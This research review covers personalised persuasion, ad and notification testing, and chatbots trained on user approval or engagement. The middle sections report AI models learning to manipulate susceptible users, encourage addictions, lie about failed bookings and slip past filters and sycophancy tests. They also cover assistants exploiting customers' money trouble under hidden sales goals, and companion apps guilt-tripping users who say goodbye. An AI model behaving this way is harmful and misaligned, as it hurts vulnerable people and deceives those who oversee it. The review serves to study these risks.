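1. For each wording, the app estimates her reply rate and how uncertain that estimate is. Before she has answered anything, it relies on the rates for her age group.
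2. It draws a random number for each wording from the reply rates that are still plausible for her, with likelier rates coming up more often.
3. It sends the wording with the higher number.
4. It records whether she replies, updates its estimate for that wording and starts again the next evening.

Because of the random draw, the app keeps trying a wording that has had an unlucky start, but rarely sends one that has clearly failed.

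The estimate combines her record with other people's. If the app gives her age group's rate the same weight as ten reminders to her, the formula is:

estimate = (her replies + 10 × her group's rate) ÷ (reminders sent to her + 10)

After she has answered 3 of 10 reminders with the doctors' wording and 5 of 10 with the other, the app estimates her reply rates at 36% and 37% and sends each wording about half the time. After 50 reminders with each wording, with 15 and 25 replies, the estimates are 32% and 46%, and the app picks the better wording more than nine times in ten.

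### How much data does a test need?

For a yes-or-no response such as a click, a rough rule gives the number of times a company must show each version:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average response rate and d is the difference the test should detect. The rule comes from the standard error of the difference between two measured rates, √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n), the typical size of the error due to chance. For a test to detect a real difference 80% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%, d must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives the multiplier, 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

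A company needs about 43,500 showings of each ad (16 × 0.011 × 0.989 ÷ 0.002²) to tell a 1.0% click rate from a 1.2% one. One person who saw 20 of these ads a day would take almost 12 years to supply that data. Telling a 30% reply rate from a 50% one takes only 96 messages of each kind (16 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2²). The woman with the sleep app would supply that data in just over six months, and someone who gets six messages a day from a chatbot would supply it in about a month.

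A system can therefore learn about frequent outcomes, such as replies, from one person, but it has to learn about rare ones, such as ad clicks and purchases, from many similar people. Dividing people into types multiplies the data it needs. With ten types, the test of the two ads takes about 870,000 showings in total, which a large platform can easily reach but most small businesses can't.

The rule is for someone who wants to be fairly sure of the answer. A company only needs to do better on average, so it can benefit from using a bandit algorithm even with weaker evidence. But one person's ad clicks provide very little evidence. Someone who saw each ad 300 times would click, on average, about 3 times on one and 3.6 times on the other.

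### Facebook's test on 689,003 people

With enough users, a company can detect effects too small for any one user to notice. The best-known example is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed one group of users fewer posts containing positive words and another group fewer posts containing negative words. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

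Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood, since someone might write less cheerfully to match her feed without feeling worse. The researchers argued that even tiny effects add up at Facebook's scale, according to *Everything we know about Facebook's secret mood manipulation experiment*.

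The effect on how much people wrote was easier to see. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, so this was arguably the more useful result for Facebook.

The study caused an outcry because Facebook had asked for no consent beyond its standard terms of service and the study had no meaningful outside ethics review, as Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent, although as a private company it had no obligation to. The experiment is a poor guide to personalised persuasion because Facebook didn't try to find out what affected each user.

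### Persuasion profiles

A *persuasion profile* is a record of which tactics work on a particular person. In *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (2012), Kaptein and Eckles tested whether people differ enough to make such a profile worthwhile. They asked 179 students to rate science fiction novels, some of which came with a persuasive line such as "Over a million copies sold!" Appeals to popularity and to expert authority raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect of the popularity appeal was negative for 41% of the students.

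That figure is probably too high, because each student saw only two books with each tactic. The negative effect was statistically significant for only 13% of students. In a second study, 70 students rated books in three weekly sessions, and the differences between them in which tactics worked largely persisted. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of these differences. A company would therefore learn more about which tactics work on someone by trying them than by asking about her personality.

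Kaptein and van Halteren tested adaptive reminders on 1,129 users of a fitness service over six months. Users wore an activity monitor and had to upload its data, and those who went several days without uploading got email reminders. The reminders used six tactics, including authority, scarcity and returning a favour, and a bandit algorithm learned which to use for each person. Kaptein and van Halteren report that adapting to people's responses made the system more effective. Since reminders went out only after these gaps, the algorithm presumably had little data on each person and relied heavily on data from everyone else.

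*Personalizing persuasive technologies* explains that a profile can also come from a questionnaire about persuasion tactics. In *Adaptive persuasive systems*, 73 people received text messages encouraging them to snack less. Messages matched to their questionnaire scores reduced snacking more than random or mismatched ones. These studies are small and come from overlapping groups of researchers. They support the idea that people respond differently to different tactics, but they don't establish how much a company would gain from exploiting those differences.

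### What political campaigns gain

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) showed video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income to more than 23,000 Americans and trained a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then showed about 5,000 other people either the ad that had done best overall, a random ad or the one the model chose for them.

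Tappin and colleagues found that choosing ads by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad raised support by 3 points, a 70% gain would make that 5.1 points. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing, and the gain from targeting varied a lot between the two policies. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4 guessed what would appeal to each person and did no better than with a general message. Tappin and colleagues may have found an advantage because they used test results to choose the ads.

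One possible reason extra traits didn't help is that a model that divides people more finely has less data on each group. Another is that people may not differ much in ways that the extra traits capture. Harukawa (2021) cites a large study of presidential campaign ads, which found that people's responses varied so little that targeting would have little to exploit.

Campaigns can gain more reliably by testing which ads work best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment that American campaigns ran with the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads, nearly all from Democratic or other left-leaning campaigns, and more than 500,000 survey respondents. In the 2020 presidential race, the average ad moved people's immediate choice of candidate by 0.8 points, and the ads' true effects had a standard deviation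 of about 0.3 points. The best of ten such ads would typically move it by about 1.3 points.

The best ad is very hard to spot without testing. Hewitt and colleagues checked 39 pairings of an ad feature with an outcome, such as whether angry ads win more votes. Only one was consistently significant across elections. Pushier ads made people like candidates more, but didn't consistently win votes. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford suggests that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

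Hewitt and colleagues also simulated Senate campaigns that could spend part of their advertising budget on testing ads. For a $1 million campaign, testing added 1,581 votes to the roughly 5,000 gained from advertising alone. For a $5 million campaign, it added 15,197 to roughly 25,000. Richer campaigns gain proportionally more because they can test more ads on more people and then show the winning ad more widely.

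These simulations assume that if an ad does 50% better in a survey, it also does 50% better in a real campaign, which nobody has properly tested. They also assume that the larger campaign spends at least half a million dollars on testing. The real experiments averaged only about 800 respondents per ad. By the rule for sample sizes, a simple comparison of vote choices would need over 400,000 people per ad to detect a difference of 0.3 points. Campaigns can reduce the noise by asking about people's views beforehand, but they must often have picked the wrong ad.

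### Models trained on clicks

Once a company has thousands of test results, it can train a model to write new messages. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image and targeting. Meta trained one model on pairs of these texts to predict which would get more clicks. It then used reinforcement learning to train a language model, AdLlama, to write text that the first model scored highly.

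In early 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to about half of 34,849 American advertisers, chosen at random, and gave the others a model that only imitated good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain could be trivial or twice as large. Advertisers with AdLlama also used 18.5% more variations of their ads, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more ads to choose from rather than from better writing.

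AdLlama learned from one batch of past results and did not adapt to individual readers. It was built on a small version of Llama 2, which is now very old, so a current model might do better. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would let the model try approaches that no human advertiser had used.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses a similar method for notifications. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes several notifications for a video in different styles, such as suspenseful or practical. Kuaishou sends different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and trains a second model to predict which gets more clicks. Given two notifications, this model picks the one with more clicks about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It chooses the notification that everyone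 else receives.

The new system's notifications had a 14% higher click rate than the ones they replaced, even though another language model had written the old ones. The number of people using the app each day rose by only 0.067%, but on an app with 300 million daily users, that would be about 200,000 more people a day. The system picks the best wording for each video rather than for each person. Kuaishou does personalise the choice of video, and in *HGenPush* (2026), a new system for making that choice raised clicks by 1.0% and daily users by 0.126%.

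Kuaishou also tried training the writing model directly on predicted clicks, as Meta had. Celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, so the model could raise its score by adding them even when they weren't in the video. Bie and colleagues judged the risk of made-up content unacceptable and went back to having the model write candidates for another model to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar problem in political conversations, where training models to persuade made them less accurate.

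In *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, Agrawal (2026) reviews other companies' results and finds that clicks rose by 8% to 14.5% over fixed templates, but only 1% to 2.5% over well-developed systems. He warns that companies often credit the wording with gains that come from better timing or targeting. His review should be read with some caution because it attributes results to PushGen that Bie and colleagues don't report.

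### Why winners disappoint

The winner of a large test is usually worse than it looks. Imagine twenty ads that all have a true click rate of 1%, each shown 10,000 times. By chance, the best performer will typically score about 1.19%, so the company will think it has found an ad 19% better than average. It can avoid this mistake by testing the winner again on new people. In many tests, no version is really better than the others. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 website experiments in which the average effect was almost exactly zero.

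A version that really does work better than the others can also stop working. People get used to a clever notification, and an ad that suits one election may not suit the next. This doesn't always happen quickly. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed tests of policy ads that researchers had run twice, six months apart, and found that the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second.

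Tests on ad platforms may also show each version to different kinds of people, a problem Eckles and colleagues raised about the personality ads. This could have affected Meta's training data. Advertisers used the same targeting for both texts in each pair, but Facebook's delivery system could still have shown them to different people, so the model may have learned partly from differences in who tends to click. The AdLlama trial was more reliable because Meta randomly assigned the advertisers.

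Testing messages by their clicks shows only which versions get clicked, however well the test is run. Meta used clicks because purchases were too rare and noisy to train on. People can click on a notification that promises a celebrity and then be annoyed by it, or visit a website because of an ad without changing their minds. In MIT's account of the microtargeting study, Tappin's co-author David Rand says that a company selling "widgets" can see whether people bought them, while a political campaign rarely finds out whether it changed a vote.

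### What a chatbot could learn from one user

Several companies have already done parts of this. Meta has trained a model on ad clicks, Kuaishou selects notifications by predicted clicks, and the language-learning app Duolingo has used a bandit for its notifications, according to Agrawal. Chai, which makes companion chatbots, has tested versions of its chatbots by how often users come back. There is no public evidence that any company runs a bandit over persuasive tactics within each user's conversations. The fitness service did something close to this by email in a trial published in 2012, so the technology is not the main obstacle.

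A chatbot can't send someone the same argument 96 times, so it would have to learn about tactics, such as appeals to authority, from many different messages. Some of those messages would be better than others, and this added noise means it would need more than 96. The person's responses could also change while the chatbot was learning, especially if they noticed that it kept mentioning experts.

A high reply rate doesn't mean that a chatbot has persuaded anyone. But people also tell chatbots what they think and have decided, and a language model could score those statements as evidence of a change of mind, which could reduce the problem that Rand describes. Purchases would still be rare, so a company selling a subscription would have to learn from thousands of other people which sales pitch works. It could learn from a user's own replies when she likes to talk and what tone she prefers.

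## Do chatbots trained on approval learn to target vulnerable people?

A company can train a chatbot on its users' approval, much as Meta trained its ad-writing model on clicks. The usual signal is *user feedback*, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. In simulations, chatbots trained this way have learned to pick out susceptible users and give them harmful advice while treating everyone else well. The best-documented real case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the chatbot flattered people in general. There is no public evidence that it singled anyone out.

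### Why targeting pays

A chatbot can get a thumbs up by giving good advice or by making someone feel good about a bad idea. Training reinforces both behaviours because they receive the same reward. Similarly, a feed trained to increase long-term viewing can do so by changing what people like.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are susceptible to manipulative advice, which tells people what they want to hear. Of these users, 90% give such advice a thumbs up, compared with only 20% of everyone else. Honest advice gets a thumbs up from 60% of users.

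| What the chatbot does | Susceptible 2% | Other 98% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises everyone honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Manipulates only the 2% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

Training that raises the average rating therefore pushes the chatbot away from manipulating everyone and towards manipulating only the susceptible 2%. This raises the average by only 0.006 compared with honesty, so an A/B test would need more than 100,000 ratings of each version to detect the difference reliably. Among susceptible users alone, about 33 ratings of each version would be enough, but testers would have to know who those users are. Training can lead the chatbot to target them without anyone identifying them, because it adjusts the model using individual conversations, and manipulation gets much higher ratings than honesty in conversations with susceptible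 users.

The chatbot also has to recognise these users. With these numbers, manipulating a user increases expected approval only if the chance that she is susceptible is above 57%. To reach that threshold, a clue has to be about 65 times as common among susceptible users as among others if 2% of users are susceptible, but only a third more common if half are.

Companies have long trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about its annotators, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. Users, however, give a chatbot information about themselves.

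### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and started again with the new version. They used four settings, and at first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour:

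| Setting | What pleased the user | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Lie that it had made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
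| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could take medicines from work and sell them to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and assured her that nobody would notice.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while responding appropriately to the others. It relied on a profile of each user, which stood in for a chatbot's memory of past conversations. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll gives the example of Pedro, who is addicted to methamphetamine and worried about losing his job. The model told him to take a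 small hit to get through the week.

The researchers never trained the model on its reasoning, but when they asked it to write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A company that checked such reasoning for stated bad intentions would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training. This helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data.

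They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging people from making them. For example, it told someone who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since the reward for manipulation remains after each fix.

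In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. This may be because users gave slightly higher ratings to the more indulgent conversations that passed the filter, and the model learned to be even more indulgent.

Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When only 2% of users in training had been susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all, presumably because nothing in the test questions marked the user as susceptible. Adding safety examples improved some scores but didn't make the therapy model much less harmful.

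### How far the result applies

The profiles made susceptible users easy to spot because they included traits such as being "extremely trusting of the chatbot therapist's advice". Williams and colleagues therefore tried less obvious clues. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, users' opening messages were identical, so the model could identify susceptible users only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

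However, half of the users in these follow-up experiments were susceptible. If the model made errors at the same rates when only 2% were, about 93% of the people it manipulated would not be susceptible, and with the invented scores above, manipulation wouldn't raise its average score. The experiments therefore show that a model can target a tiny minority using obvious clues or a large group using subtler ones, but not that it can target a tiny minority using subtle clues.

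The users were also simulated, and parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. But Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and others, training on human ratings taught models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

Larger models don't necessarily behave better. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment, training 11 older open models in three of the settings, with half of the users susceptible. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81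 and 0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal partly to how the model could tell that a user was easily persuaded. In the therapy setting, its instructions told it to act as a therapist and described the user that way. In the advice setting, it had to infer this from how much the user seemed to want validation. Larger models apparently treated an explicit warning as a reason to take care, but were also better at detecting and exploiting an unstated weakness. Chatbots seldom get an explicit warning about real users, so the advice setting is probably the better guide to how they would treat them. All 11 models were small, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment on a leading model.

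Many newer models will exploit a vulnerability if a company tells them to sell something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as companies' customer assistants, with hidden instructions to promote an option they wouldn't otherwise recommend. One airline customer, who said money was extremely tight, asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, promoted the hidden option in at most 2.1% of its replies. The customers were fictional and the models were following instructions, so although the study shows that most of these models can exploit people, it doesn't show that training on approval would teach them to.

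### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. For an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

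*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that in A/B tests before the launch, users preferred answers from the new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off because it was too eager to continue conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the new version on the basis of the A/B results.

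OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Users complained at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

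The late-March version that OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' judgement, and block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

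The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a chatbot sycophantic and that A/B tests can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It isn't evidence of targeting, because the flattery was widespread, which is also why people noticed it quickly. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, far fewer people would have had reason to complain.

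OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. Memory could supply the same kind of clues as the profiles in the simulations.

Other teams have also had trouble training on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn heart-shaped "Love Reactions". When the researchers gave this reward a large weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often earned hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in public use, reports that people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. Its developers decided against using predicted thumbs ratings directly as a training reward, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking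 possible answers.

### What people reward

Experiments confirm that people like being agreed with, even when it does them no good. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants considered these chatbots unbiased and preferred them to ones that challenged their views.

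Ratings from everyday use also support this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It mostly arose when Claude endorsed what users already believed, including elaborate theories that people were persecuting them.

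In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs. When users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, ratings were below average, often because the users already regretted it. A thumbs up therefore seems least informative when the user hasn't realised that anything is wrong.

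The people who gave these ratings chose to do so, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The risk was greater in conversations with more vulnerable users, but this doesn't show that Claude targeted them, since people in a crisis may ask a chatbot to make more of their decisions.

Companies usually train chatbots using a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, rather than directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The extra criteria may have removed the bias towards disempowering answers, but they didn't make the model favour less disempowering ones.

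### Testing for targeting

Companies now measure sycophancy more carefully. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In a sample of real use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward for avoiding sycophancy, so companies can use the same method to reduce it.

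Commercial pressure can work against such improvements. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A low average score for sycophancy doesn't rule out targeting, since the model that exploited 2% of simulated users did as well on standard tests as the original. A more direct test is to ask a chatbot the same question twice and change only what it knows about the user. Jiang and colleagues had some customers say that money was extremely tight and others say that it was not an issue. Across nine open models, adding a hidden sales goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more among the customers who were short of money than among the others. A company could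 run the same comparison before and after training a chatbot on user feedback, varying details such as a recent bereavement or a gambling debt, to see whether the difference grew.

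## What happens to people who use chatbots built to keep them talking?

A company can select a chatbot's replies by whether users keep talking and come back, rather than by whether users approve of the answers. One companion app has shown that this works. Researchers know much less about how it affects users, because most trials have tested ordinary chatbots for a few minutes a day. In those trials, people usually felt better right after a conversation but were no less lonely weeks later, and in the largest trial they became lonelier.

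### Choosing replies that bring people back

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai designed its companion chatbots to keep users talking. The researchers labelled millions of past replies by what the user did next, and trained a small model to predict those reactions. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score.

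Researchers tried two signals of a good reply, which were that the user carried on talking and that the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. For 30 days, separate groups of new users had either the ordinary chatbot or a version that chose replies using one or both signals.

| Signal used to choose replies | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
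| --- | --- | --- |
| User carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of people using the ordinary chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%. In other tests, better selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

Choosing replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in return visits. A company that wants people to subscribe for months may therefore not want a chatbot that prolongs every chat. Some of the gain probably came from filtering out bad replies, since the underlying model, GPT-J, was weak even for 2023. People may have come back because the chatbot had become more enjoyable to talk to.

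Irvine and colleagues report only engagement and ratings, but Chai could also have checked whether its users were better off. It had already assigned them at random, and with 10,000 people in each group, a short loneliness questionnaire could have detected a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations if everyone had answered.

### What companion apps say to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the company a clear signal that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye.

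Two of the researchers judged 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz to be manipulative, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested most of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

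| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay afterwards in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds |
| Guilt: the chatbot needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Fear of missing out: one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds |
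| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed to hear one more thing from the chatbot, and anger helped to explain the extra messages they sent after every tactic to keep them talking. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. Some were just being polite. Among 250 participants who kept writing, 43% replied courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

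In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a plain goodbye, 70 after the guilt appeal and 74 after the grabbed arm. After the hint of one more thing to say, which was the tactic that held people longest, it was 43, no worse than the plain goodbye. A company that tested farewells on both time spent and cancellations would probably drop the guilt appeal and the grabbed arm and keep the hint.

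An extra 82 seconds from a paid participant doesn't show that anyone would use the app more over a month. The audit also can't show that companies designed these replies. Language models learn from fiction, and a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend may cling because such characters do in stories. Chai openly selected replies for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, which is some evidence against blaming engagement training alone. Whatever the cause, Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid these replies.

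### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and there was no control group without a chatbot.

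In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people using voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because voice itself made people use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text). At six minutes a day, for example, it compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. In their revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

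People who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But this is only a correlation. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

A British trial varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend people. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship.

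In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. People grew most attached to moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

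None of this detectably changed people's emotional or social health. The trial could rule out effects on emotional health larger than about 0.05 SD in either direction, at least for this amount of use.

Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of dependence in the 23% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That percentage is weak evidence by itself because people were sorted by whether two noisy measures rose or fell, and chance alone would put many people in this group. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret.

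Because the appeal of a very friendly chatbot fades, a company that chooses between chatbots using ratings from first conversations will overestimate how much people will like the very friendly one a month later.

### Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness?

People who talk to companion chatbots feel less lonely for a short time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. People also felt less lonely after daily conversations over a week. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an empathetic chatbot worked better than one that was merely helpful, and the researchers think this was mainly because it made people feel heard.

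Trials that measured loneliness over several weeks have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-year students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a supportive chatbot, texted a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood after a chat, but didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal did.

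In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 adults spend ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the study. This is evidence against the view that companion chatbots addict everyone who tries them.

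In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), so it could detect effects too small for most people to notice.

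It is less clear that the AI itself made people feel worse. Having to go over personal problems every day might do that even if people wrote about them in a diary. Fréget told Fortune that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". A third group, assigned to write about the same subjects without an AI, would have tested whether the AI made a difference. The increase in dinners eaten alone does suggest that the conversations displaced some time with other people.

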